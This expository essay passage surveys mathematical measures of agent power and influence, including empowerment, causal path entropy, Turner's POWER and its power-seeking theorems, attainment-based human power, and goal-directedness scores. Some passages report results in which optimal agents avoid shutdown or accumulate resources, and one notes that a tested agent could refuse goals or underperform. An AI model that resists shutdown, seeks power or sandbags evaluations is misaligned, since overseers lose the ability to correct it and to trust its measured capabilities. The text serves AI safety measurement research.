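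Reacting to noise, however, counts fully toward plasticity. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) developed a way to compute behaviour that maximizes plasticity. They gave a simulated agent a choice between a room where it could move freely and a room where every action took it to a random place. The agent chose the random room. In a smaller test with two states and two actions, the method produced an agent with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

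### Horizons, sensors and trivial distinctions

The choice of horizon can change which situation has more empowerment. Over one step, an agent at the centre of the closed 3-by-3 grid has 2.32 bits. An agent that can only go forward, go back or stay in a long corridor has 1.58 bits. Over five steps, the agent in the grid can reach all nine cells, which gives 3.17 bits, but the agent in the corridor can reach eleven, which gives 3.46 bits.

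Short horizons can also miss influence altogether. In another of Belikov's examples, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and a screen then shows whether the two choices differed. If both choices are random, neither alone gives any information about the screen, but together they determine what it shows. The two-step empowerment is 1 bit, although adding up the information from the separate steps gives zero. An agent that prepares now and acts later can therefore look powerless over a short horizon, and long horizons are hard to use because they require so much computation.

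The choice of sensors matters as much. On an unlimited grid, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent can push. If the sensor shows where the box is, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the sensor doesn't show the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, though the agent can still push it. In the T-maze, Wilson and colleagues had to leave out some of the sensors in a standard software version. Those sensors report the agent's position, so with them all three actions have distinguishable results from the start, and visiting the cue can't increase empowerment.

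Effects that the agent can't sense add nothing to its empowerment, which is a serious limitation if the purpose is to measure the agent's effect on others. An evaluator can avoid the problem by replacing the agent's sensor with an outcome space they choose, but then has to decide which effects to include.

More detail is not always better, because distinctions that matter to nobody also add bits. A dial that sets a decorative lamp to any of 1,024 shades gives 10 bits of empowerment, while a switch that can cut off a hospital's electricity gives 1 bit. Belikov warns that an agent rewarded for empowerment might get stuck playing with a switch that has many settings, or writing random symbols in a notebook. Two such agents could also earn high rewards by exchanging meaningless messages, if each replied predictably.

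Continuous quantities make this problem worse. When noise is normally distributed and already small, halving its standard deviation adds almost 1 bit of empowerment, whether or not anyone would notice the difference. With no noise, empowerment is infinite. Ji and colleagues prove that in continuous environments, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still give an agent almost no ability to adapt to a new goal.

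Wilson and colleagues suggest calculating empowerment only over the observations about which an agent has preferences. For an agent that doesn't care about colour, this would remove the 10 bits for the lamp. But it would also make the measure depend on the agent's goals, which empowerment was meant to avoid. If the concern is what an AI system might do to people, those people's preferences would be a better guide to which outcomes to distinguish. Even then, the capacity formula weights every remaining distinction equally, so a switch for the hospital's electricity would count the same as a switch for a single street lamp.

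## Is keeping many futures open a sign of intelligence?

Empowerment counts only the futures that an agent's own actions can bring about. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) counts every future open to a system, including those that depend on chance. It proposes that a force pushing a system toward states with more possible futures can produce behaviour that looks intelligent, such as using tools and cooperating.

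The idea extends a familiar kind of force. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can coil up in far more ways than they can lie straight, so random jostling tends to coil them. Physicists call this an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer replace the arrangements a system could be in now with the paths it could follow from now until a time horizon τ. **Causal path entropy** is the entropy of those paths, given the present state x. For a finite number of paths it is, in bits,

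S(x, τ) = Σ Pr(path|x) log₂ (1/Pr(path|x))

The force pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

F = T × (gradient of S at x)

It has two free parameters. T sets the strength of the force, and τ sets how far into the future the paths run.

For example, suppose a particle in a row of five cells moves one cell left or right at random at each step, except that from an end cell it can only move inward. Over one step, the path entropy is 0 bits at either end and 1 bit in each of the other cells, so the force doesn't favour the middle cell over its neighbours. Over two steps, the path entropy is 1 bit at the ends, 1.5 bits in the cells next to them and 2 bits in the middle, so the force pushes the particle to the middle.

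The force depends only on how path entropy differs between states. Wissner-Gross and Freer list three cases in which it vanishes: when the system moves in the same way wherever it is, when the time horizon τ is zero, and when the system and its environment are deterministic. In the last case, each state leads to exactly one path, so path entropy is zero everywhere.

### Four simulations

In the simplest simulation, the force pushed a particle to the middle of a two-dimensional box, the place farthest from the walls. In another, a pole hung from a cart. The force acted only on the cart, but the cart swung the pole upright and kept it balanced. According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, this happened because an upright pole takes less energy to swing to any other angle. Letting the pole whirl round would also take it through many angles, but always in the same direction, which would limit the range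 of its momentum.

The remaining simulations imitated tests of animal intelligence. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc couldn't fit into a tube that held a small disc. The force acted on the large disc, which knocked a second small disc into the tube, freeing the first. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments could pull a third disc within reach by pushing down on handles at either end of a string. They had to push at the same time, because one disc alone would pull much less strongly and could drag the string away from the other. The force acted on each disc independently, but the two lined up, pushed down together and brought the third disc into their compartments.

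These results required a strong force and a long horizon. For the cart, the energy of the force had to exceed the energy needed to lift the pole, and the horizon τ had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle.

The formula counts the possible movements of everything in the simulation, so freeing a trapped disc, or any other object, raises the count. The large disc would presumably have tipped over a jar of marbles just as readily, whereas a chimpanzee uses a stick to get food because it wants the food.

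### Critics and a partial defence

Wissner-Gross called the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence" in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013). He said that Entropica, the software that ran the simulations, determines its own objective without anyone specifying a goal.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernest Davis replied in the *New Yorker* with "A Grand Unified Theory of Everything" (6 May 2013, as listed in Davis's *Writings for a general audience*). They objected that the physics was made up, since real particles don't behave this way, and that the claims about intelligence went far beyond the examples. Ball at first protested against their criticism, but came to think it was aimed mainly at the publicity, especially a video promoting Entropica (*Stuck in the middle again*, 2013).

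Ball still defended the paper. He argued that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different rule, and that doing so can show which features of a theory matter. But he found the video exaggerated, including its claim that Entropica can earn money trading stocks without being told to. He couldn't tell whether Entropica had made any money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulation. Davis told him that part of the disagreement was between disciplines. A physicist may admire a single equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want theories that explain or compute more, and care little about simplicity.

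Ball's distinction between the paper and its publicity is mostly fair, though the paper claims more than he suggests. It proposes the force as the basis for a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour and suggests uses in cosmology and in defining wealth, but four small simulations are weak evidence for such broad claims.

For measuring steering, the source of the foresight matters more than whether the force exists in nature. Quanta Magazine's *How Life (and Death) Spring From Disorder* (2017) points out that the simulated objects are given some knowledge of the future, which living things generally lack. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could estimate the force by simulating many possible futures with a learned model of the world. Most of the intelligence might then lie in learning that model, a process their theory doesn't explain.

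Kappen (2013) objected in *Comment* that if random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, every state has the same path entropy and the force is zero. Walls don't change this if objects simply bounce off them. In the row of five cells, suppose a particle that hits an end wall bounces back into the same cell. Each step then has two equally likely results, wherever the particle is, so the two-step path entropy is 2 bits in all five cells.

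According to Kappen, the simulations meet these conditions, so the theory can't explain why the particle moved to the middle or why the cart balanced the pole. The two puzzles might be an exception if some of their variables were hidden. If Kappen is right, the behaviour in the simpler simulations must come from a detail that the published theory leaves out.

He also points out that path entropy diverges when time is continuous. One could instead measure the divergence from a reference motion, but the paper doesn't specify one. The reference motion would be a default distribution, and choosing it would involve the same difficulty as choosing the default for optimization power.

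### Chance and control

Path entropy and empowerment can give opposite results. Suppose a fair eight-sided die determines the next state, whatever the agent does. The path entropy is 3 bits and the empowerment is 0. Now suppose the agent has eight actions, each of which always leads to a different state. Its empowerment is 3 bits, but once its action is fixed there is only one path, so the path entropy is 0. The path entropy is 3 bits only if we treat the action as random.

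*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) explains empowerment as a combination of variety and control. The mutual information between an action A and the next state S′ is H(S′) − H(S′|A). The first term is the variety of the results, and the second is the part of that variety that the action doesn't control. The difference is 3 − 3 = 0 bits for the die and 3 − 0 = 3 bits for the eight reliable actions.

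The table adds an intermediate case, in which each of four actions leads to one of two equally likely states, and no two actions can lead to the same state. The table covers one step and counts only state paths. "Random" means all actions are equally likely.

| Situation | Path entropy, action settled (bits) | Path entropy, action random (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die decides | 3 | 3 | 0 |
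| Four partly reliable actions | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Eight reliable actions | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With random actions, path entropy can't distinguish complete control from none. With settled actions, it puts the situations in the opposite order from empowerment.

Over several steps, path entropy also counts different routes to the same place separately. If an agent on a grid moves up or right at random, it has four two-step paths, so its path entropy is 2 bits. But going up and then right leads to the same cell as going right and then up, so there are only three destinations and its two-step empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

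None of the four simulations included anything like the die. Wissner-Gross and Freer applied random disturbances only to the parts that the force could move, for example to the cart but not the pole. The disturbances therefore acted much like random actions, and the futures they opened up were mostly ones that those parts could influence. This may be why the behaviour looked purposeful. It may also be why *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes the proposal as very similar to empowerment, but motivated by thermodynamics instead of evolution and psychology.

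In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) removed the uncontrolled part. Their agent chooses only its first action, and the score is how much information that action gives about the whole path that follows. They tested it on a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The agent swung the pendulum back and forth until it reached the top, after about 10 seconds, and then kept it there. An agent maximizing ordinary empowerment did the same in about 13 seconds. So an agent can do this kind of balancing without counting uncontrolled futures.

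### Later versions

Some later work uses path entropy to model groups. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) applies it to animals choosing between branching options. In the model, every path to a final option is equally likely, so if one branch leads to three final options and the other to one, an animal takes the first branch three quarters of the time. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes agents that estimate the path entropy at their location and move toward higher values. Populations of these agents can organize themselves into spatial patterns.

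Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, score randomness in an agent's choices separately from randomness in their results. At each step, the agent receives

α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s,A)

where s is the current state, α is positive, and β sets how much the agent values unpredictable results. Later steps count for less.

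The choice of β determines whether noise attracts the agent. Suppose an agent picks at random among four actions. In one room, each action has a single predictable result. In another, every action sends the agent to one of eight neighbouring cells at random. With α = β = 1, a step is worth 2 bits in the predictable room and 2 + 3 = 5 bits in the noisy one. With β = 0, both rooms are worth 2 bits, and with β = −1, the noisy room is worth −1 bit. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated agents with access to a noisy room and found that a higher β attracted them to it more strongly. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time in the noisy room, because they couldn't reliably get food there.

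Agents in other simulations behaved in more varied ways. In one with β = 0, an agent that needed food to keep moving explored all four rooms of a building. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, and one that moved at random starved. In another simulation, a mouse lured a cat around an obstacle and then ate the food the cat had left unguarded. The mouse ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded only for staying alive ran clockwise 90 per cent of the time.

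These agents avoided death, although nobody gave them the goal of surviving, because a dead agent has only one possible future. This behavior depends on how the designer sets up the simulation. If dying had led to a hundred random states instead of one permanent state, an agent with a high enough β might have sought it out.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested a cart and pole. Their agent kept swinging the pole from side to side, while agents that maximized empowerment, or received a reward just for staying within the permitted range, kept it close to upright. Agents with different aims can therefore balance the pole, so balancing is weak evidence that an agent is trying to keep its futures open.

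### Scoring an AI system

Path entropy is a poor score for a particular AI system because it counts randomness that the system doesn't control, as well as choices that make no difference. Suppose a language-model agent writes a routine letter in ten steps, choosing at random among four equally good wordings at each step. Its path entropy is 20 bits. An agent that empties a bank account by the same ten steps every time scores zero if the bank's software responds predictably. Making the first agent's choices more random could raise its score without making it more capable.

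An evaluator could instead check whether a system tends to move toward states with more possible futures. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an AI system can get more of what it values by keeping its options open, so this tendency could be a sign of planning. But a planner also has to give up options to achieve things. A chess program ends the game when it forces checkmate, and a program that always avoided this to keep playing would never win.

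## Does having influence mean being able to reach goals?

Empowerment and path entropy don't refer to goals. Another approach defines power as the ability to attain many different goals, so that influence counts only if some goal could make use of it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, represent each possible goal as a reward function, which gives every state a number, and average over many of them:

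POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward that an agent starting in state s could expect to collect if its reward function were R. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each step's reward count γ times as much as the previous step's. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor at the front turns the total over all future steps into an average per step.

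Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets an average reward of 1/2 per step, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3. With k states, POWER is k/(k + 1), which gives 4/5 for four states and 8/9 for eight. Each time the number of options doubles, empowerment rises by one bit, but POWER rises by less and less because the new options are rarely much better than the best of the old ones.

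POWER also includes control over intermediate states, which ordinary empowerment can miss. Suppose an agent chooses one of two lunches and later has one of two dinners. In one town it chooses the two meals separately, and in another the choice of lunch determines the dinner. One-step and two-step empowerment are 1 bit in both towns. But if each meal's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the best total averages 1.33 in the first town and 1.23 in the second. Turner and colleagues, who give a similar example, say that measuring influence over whole trajectories instead of final states could fix this problem with empowerment.

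POWER has the weakness of assuming that the agent always finds the best policy. A person could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but few would say that person has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five possible end states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent scores 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the end states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five.

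### Do most goals favour power?

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the average includes only a function that rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. To get more general results, Turner and colleagues count the ways of assigning rewards to states. Suppose an agent can shut down permanently or settle in either of two rooms. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three end states. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other four.

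"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, under certain symmetry conditions, an action that leaves more options open is optimal at least as often as one that leaves fewer. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's real score. But leading to higher POWER does not always make an action optimal more often. In one of the paper's environments, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to 2/3, but north is optimal for only a third of reward functions because it is usually a detour.

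Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, though they say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the argument to agents that don't act optimally.

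Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that reward functions shouldn't be counted as if nobody had chosen them. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of reassigning these acts' moral values among them would make helping the wrong choice, but that gives no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

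In Thorstad's most useful example for measurement, he replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. With eight such states and the same two rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 80 per cent of assignments, so the same counting argument implies that most agents would go there. That would give designers an easy way to keep agents harmless. But if the argument fails because agents would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, then we can't tell what agents will do by counting states.

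POWER has the same problem, because someone has to decide which differences between states an agent could care about. An agent in Dreamland has a POWER of 8/9, compared with 2/3 for one that can choose between the two rooms. If all eight Dreamland states must have the same reward, the Dreamland agent's POWER falls to 1/2.

### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure the power of people instead of AI agents, and use an explicit list of goals. Each goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which a room is warm. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the later version described here. For a goal g and a state s, it defines an attainment score C(s, g) by a recursion:

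- C(s, g) = 1 if s satisfies g
- C(s, g) = 0 if the interaction has ended in s without satisfying g
- C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, otherwise

For example, suppose a person has two attempts to open a jammed door, each attempt works half the time, and γ is 0.9. Before the last attempt, C is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Before the first, C is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.65. Without discounting, C before the first attempt would be the probability of success, 0.75.

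The average over next states uses a model of how the person would really pursue the goal, including habits and mistakes. Someone buying a lottery ticket therefore gets almost no credit for the possibility of picking the winner.

**Attainment power**, which Heitzig and Potham call individual power, combines the scores for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, over all goals g

The exponent ζ, which is applied to each goal's probability of success, is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can reliably attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. With ζ = 2, four goals that each have a 1/2 chance of success contribute (1/2)² = 1/4 each. These sum to 1, so the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power, while two certain goals would give 1 bit.

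The formula follows from seven axioms. The first four require that the labels of the goals don't matter, that power rises continuously with each score, that goals equally attainable in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher, and that adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. Together these imply that the formula contains a sum of some function of the scores. The fifth requires that shifting attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so the function must curve upward. The sixth requires that discounting every goal equally doesn't change the ranking, so the function must be C raised to some exponent. The seventh requires power to add up over independent situations, which produces the logarithm.

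The fifth axiom is the most questionable. With ζ = 2, a person who can attain either of two goals 70 per cent of the time scores log₂(2 × 0.49), slightly less than 0. Someone who is certain to get one of them and can never get the other scores exactly 0. The second person therefore ranks higher despite having no choice. A goal that would come about whatever the person did also counts in full, so the measure doesn't distinguish steering from luck.

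### Power across many people

The 2026 paper also combines the power of different people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), over all people

where ξ is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, P is −0.09, though their total is the same. With ξ = 2, no gain for three people who have 1 bit each can make up for a fourth person's loss of their only bit. Similar formulas combine P over time and over uncertain futures, with extra weight on those in which people have little power.

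P falls whenever another person joins the group, even if nobody's own power changes. For example, P is 2 for one person with 2 bits of power, but 1 for two such people. Heitzig and Potham expect similar problems to arise in very large settings, as they do in theories of welfare.

The measure is intended as an objective for AI systems. In the paper's analysis, a system pursuing it would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with longer menus. If a person is 20 times as likely to choose the option they want as any other single option, the best menu has about 19 options when ζ = 2. The person would then get what they want only 53 per cent of the time, so maximising the measure means accepting many mistakes in exchange for variety. The system would usually let people pause it, but would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently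 lose its help.

### From attainment to empowerment

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026) connects attainment power to empowerment. In its setting, a person pursues one of N goals with help from a machine that doesn't know which one. **Goal revelation** is the mutual information between the person's goal and the resulting trajectory, or how much an observer would learn about the goal by watching what happens. If all N goals are equally likely beforehand, goal revelation is at most log₂ N bits.

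They prove that

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

where the directed information runs from the person's actions to the trajectory. Starting from the right, empowerment is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, so the person's actual behaviour can't exceed it. Directed information is at least as large as revelation because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions.

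The floor comes from a guessing argument. If people usually attain their goals, and no trajectory satisfies two goals, an observer can usually identify the goal by looking at which one the trajectory satisfied. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can be about a thing they usually guess correctly. If c is the average probability of success and is at least 1/N, then with ζ = 1 and no discounting the floor is

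B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂ (N − 1)

where h(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c. With four goals and a 90 per cent success rate, B is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. At 25 per cent, which blind luck could achieve, it is 0.

This argument fails if goals overlap. Suppose a jammed thermostat always holds a room at 20–25 °C, and the list of goals is "above 10 °C", "above 15 °C" and "below 30 °C". The occupant has no influence over the temperature, but all three goals are certain to be met, so the occupant has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of attainment power.

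Revelation can fall short of log₂ N because different goals can lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours can lead to the same trajectory. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal, however competent the person is.

### Influence without attainment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a large value for one quantity in the chain doesn't guarantee a large value for those below it. In their first example, a person has three steps and wants to enter one of four rooms. One machine keeps the rooms closed but lets the person use a board with seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or wait, so there are 8³ = 512 possible trajectories and the empowerment is 9 bits. But the person can't reach any goal, and the trajectory carries no information about which room they wanted.

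A second machine, the assistant, opens the rooms and freezes the switches. The person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay out, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits of empowerment. The person can reach every goal with certainty. A machine that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the useless board, and adding more switches would widen the gap in empowerment without limit.

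One reply is to define outcomes only by where the person ends up. Empowerment would then be 0 bits with the board and log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits with the assistant. This works, but it requires knowing that the person cares about rooms and not switches, which is the same information the list of goals provides.

In the second example, a person chooses one of two goals, and an interface delivers it 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it fails in the same way for both goals. An observer learns the goal whenever the interface works, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the connections so that each choice delivers the other goal, revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer what the person wanted. But the success rate drops from 90 per cent to 0, and the floor from 0.53 bits to 0.

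| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch board | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Assistant | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |
| Working interface | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Swapped interface | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |

As with the cross-wired thermostat, a person who notices the swap can succeed as often as before. The zero therefore reflects the person's mistaken beliefs as well as the interface. But no change in the person's beliefs would open the closed rooms.

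### Random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in less contrived cases by simulating 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve the goal they had.

On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Identifying the person's goal takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so most of the information about it stayed hidden. Nearly all of the shortfall came from the randomness of the results, and only 0.14 bits came from goals that shared a best action.

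Attainment power averaged 1.228 bits with ζ = 1, about twice the empowerment. It can exceed empowerment because only the lower bound derived from it has to be lower than empowerment. A bit of attainment power is therefore not interchangeable with a bit of empowerment.

Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 per cent. Two random choices among 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, so comparing the agreement to a coin flip, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, understates it. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation. However, the simulation's design makes agreement more likely, because it has no useless switches or swapped connections. The agreement also weakened as the number of actions and goals grew.

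### A floor from interaction logs

The first floor depends on how a person would fare with goals they may not have, which logs can't show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second floor from two averages that logs can supply. One is the success rate p, the share of sessions in which people attain the goal they were pursuing. The other is the average number K of goals on the list that a session satisfies, wanted or not. If the list has N goals, a session satisfies a random one with probability q = K/N. Then

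goal revelation ≥ p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the divergence between success when people pursue a goal and success by chance, and it allows goals to overlap.

Suppose a booking assistant has a list of 20 goals, its users succeed 80 per cent of the time, and an average session satisfies two goals. Then q is 0.1 and the floor is

0.8 × log₂ 8 + 0.2 × log₂ (0.2/0.9) = 2.40 − 0.43 = 1.97 bits

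If the success rate, p, falls to 50 per cent and K stays the same, the floor falls to 0.74 bits. At 10 per cent, which is the chance rate, q, the floor is 0. But if nobody ever succeeds, it rises again to 0.15 bits, because failing more often than chance also gives some information about the goal. Anyone using the floor as a warning sign therefore needs to check that p is above q.

The calculation requires a fixed list of goals, a label for the goal each user was pursuing, and a record of which of those goals each session satisfied. Someone also has to decide where one session ends and the next begins. The proof assumes that all the goals are equally common. If they aren't, an analyst could weight the sessions so that each goal counts equally, as long as users pursue every goal at least sometimes.

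Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that this floor could help track whether people gradually lose power to AI systems, though they warn against training a system on it because that would corrupt the measurement. But it is a floor on revelation, and their own example shows that revelation can stay high when nobody gets what they want. The success rate is more direct evidence of people's power. The analyst already needs that rate to calculate the floor, which mainly adds a correction for chance.

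### When the machine is the agent

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure the power of a human helped by a machine. The same formulas can apply to an AI agent, with people and the rest of the world as its environment, but they then measure the agent's power instead of the human's.

A floor is useful for showing that people have enough power. With an AI agent, we usually want to show that it doesn't have too much, which requires an upper limit. The chain can provide one when goals don't overlap. If an agent has only 0.5 bits of empowerment, the floor can't exceed 0.5 bits, and with four goals the average success rate can't exceed about 65 per cent. But this limits only the average, so the agent might still achieve one particular goal every time.

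An AI agent is easier to test in one respect, because a tester can give it each goal on the list and count its successes instead of modelling what it would do. The result shows how the agent performs when someone assigns it a goal. If the agent refuses some goals or doesn't try its hardest, the result may understate what it could do.

Treating all goals alike avoids judging which of people's goals are worthwhile, but for an AI agent it can hide a serious danger, just as empowerment can. If an agent can reliably attain 1,000 harmless goals and then gains the ability to shut down a hospital's electricity, its attainment power rises from log₂ 1,000 to log₂ 1,001, or by 0.0014 bits. If shutting down the electricity isn't on the list of goals, the score doesn't change at all.

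### Who writes the list?

Splitting one goal into several can reverse a comparison of attainment power. Suppose one café reliably serves any kind of tea but no other drink, and another serves only coffee and juice. If the goals are tea, coffee and juice, the first café gives its customers 0 bits of attainment power and the second gives them 1. If the list replaces tea with black, green, white and mint tea, the first café gives 2 bits and the second still gives 1.

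Padding the list can also produce false guarantees. If the booking company adds 180 goals that nobody pursues or attains, N rises to 200 and q falls to 0.01. The formula then gives a floor of 4.60 bits. But users still pursue only the original 20 goals, which can't carry more than log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, so the supposed floor is higher than the true maximum. The error comes from assuming that users are equally likely to pursue all 200 goals, and a company that wanted a good score would have a reason to assume this.

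Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen or manipulated list of goals can distort their measure. They hope to derive lists from language models' general knowledge of human goals, which would avoid the need for data about individuals. Alternatively, they propose treating every possible state, or every possible continuation of the present state, as a goal.

That alternative brings back the problem with the switch board. Ignoring discounting, a person with the board has 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 possible continuations over three steps, including the one in which nothing has happened yet, which gives 9.19 bits of attainment power. A person with the assistant has 16 continuations, or 4 bits, if entering a room ends the interaction. The useless board again scores higher, because each arrangement of the switches now counts as something a person might want.

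Another of their suggestions is to weight goals by how likely people are to have them. This would reduce the effect of splitting and padding, since four kinds of tea could share the weight of one goal. For an AI agent, an evaluator could instead weight goals by the harm that achieving them would do. In both cases, the result depends on the weights as well as the list of goals.

If one agent is at least as likely as another to attain every goal that anyone might list, it scores at least as high no matter which goals and weights the evaluator chooses. This is close to Oberman's ordering, which doesn't use numbers. If each agent is better at some goals, the evaluator can change which one scores higher by changing the list.

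## How can one tell whether a system is pursuing a goal?

A system can have influence without pursuing a goal, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed with their switch board. Attainment power and Yudkowsky's measure both refer to goals that the evaluator has to supply. To find out what a system is steering toward, one has to start from its behaviour and infer a goal that might explain it.

Researchers have not agreed on what a goal is. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure in an AI system. One of its examples is a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the customer's address, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. Someone who saw only the flight might conclude that the map was correct and that the drone's goal was to put pizzas on highways. Many such pairs of goal and belief are consistent with the same behaviour, so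 one can't infer both from behaviour without further assumptions. But one can still check how well a particular goal predicts what the system does.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The measure, **maximum entropy goal-directedness**, is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

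A goal alone doesn't give a prediction, because a system may pursue it well or badly. For each level of success the system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random way of behaving that reaches exactly that level. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action a in situation s is proportional to

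e^(β × U(a, s))

where U(a, s) is the expected utility of the action and β is the degree of rationality. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. The score uses whichever β fits the behaviour best:

goal-directedness = max over β of the average of Σ [log₂ p_β(choice) − log₂ (1/m)]

The sum covers all the system's decisions, p_β is the predicted probability of the choice it made, and m is the number of actions it could have taken. The average is over the system's actual behaviour.

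In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β is 0.69, which predicts exactly that percentage, and the score is

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ (1/2) = −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits

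or 0.19 nats, the unit MacDermott and colleagues use. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit.

The score also equals the behaviour's divergence from random choice minus its divergence from the best-fitting pursuit of the goal. Suppose the mouse has three corridors to choose from, takes the one with cheese 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise always takes the same one of the two empty corridors. Its behaviour diverges from random choice by 0.86 bits. It diverges from the best-fitting pursuit of cheese by 0.2 bits, because that goal doesn't explain the preference for one empty corridor over the other. The score is therefore 0.66 bits.

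### What the score does and doesn't depend on

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling or shifting the utilities doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. If β were fixed at 1, the mouse that always finds the cheese would score 0.82 bits, and doubling the utilities would raise its score to 0.97.

They also prove that the score is never negative. It is 0 for random behaviour and reaches its maximum, the sum of log₂ m over all decisions, when every choice is the single best option. Ten decisions like the mouse's therefore allow a score of up to 10 bits. A high score may reflect a long test as well as a consistent agent, so scores from tests of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

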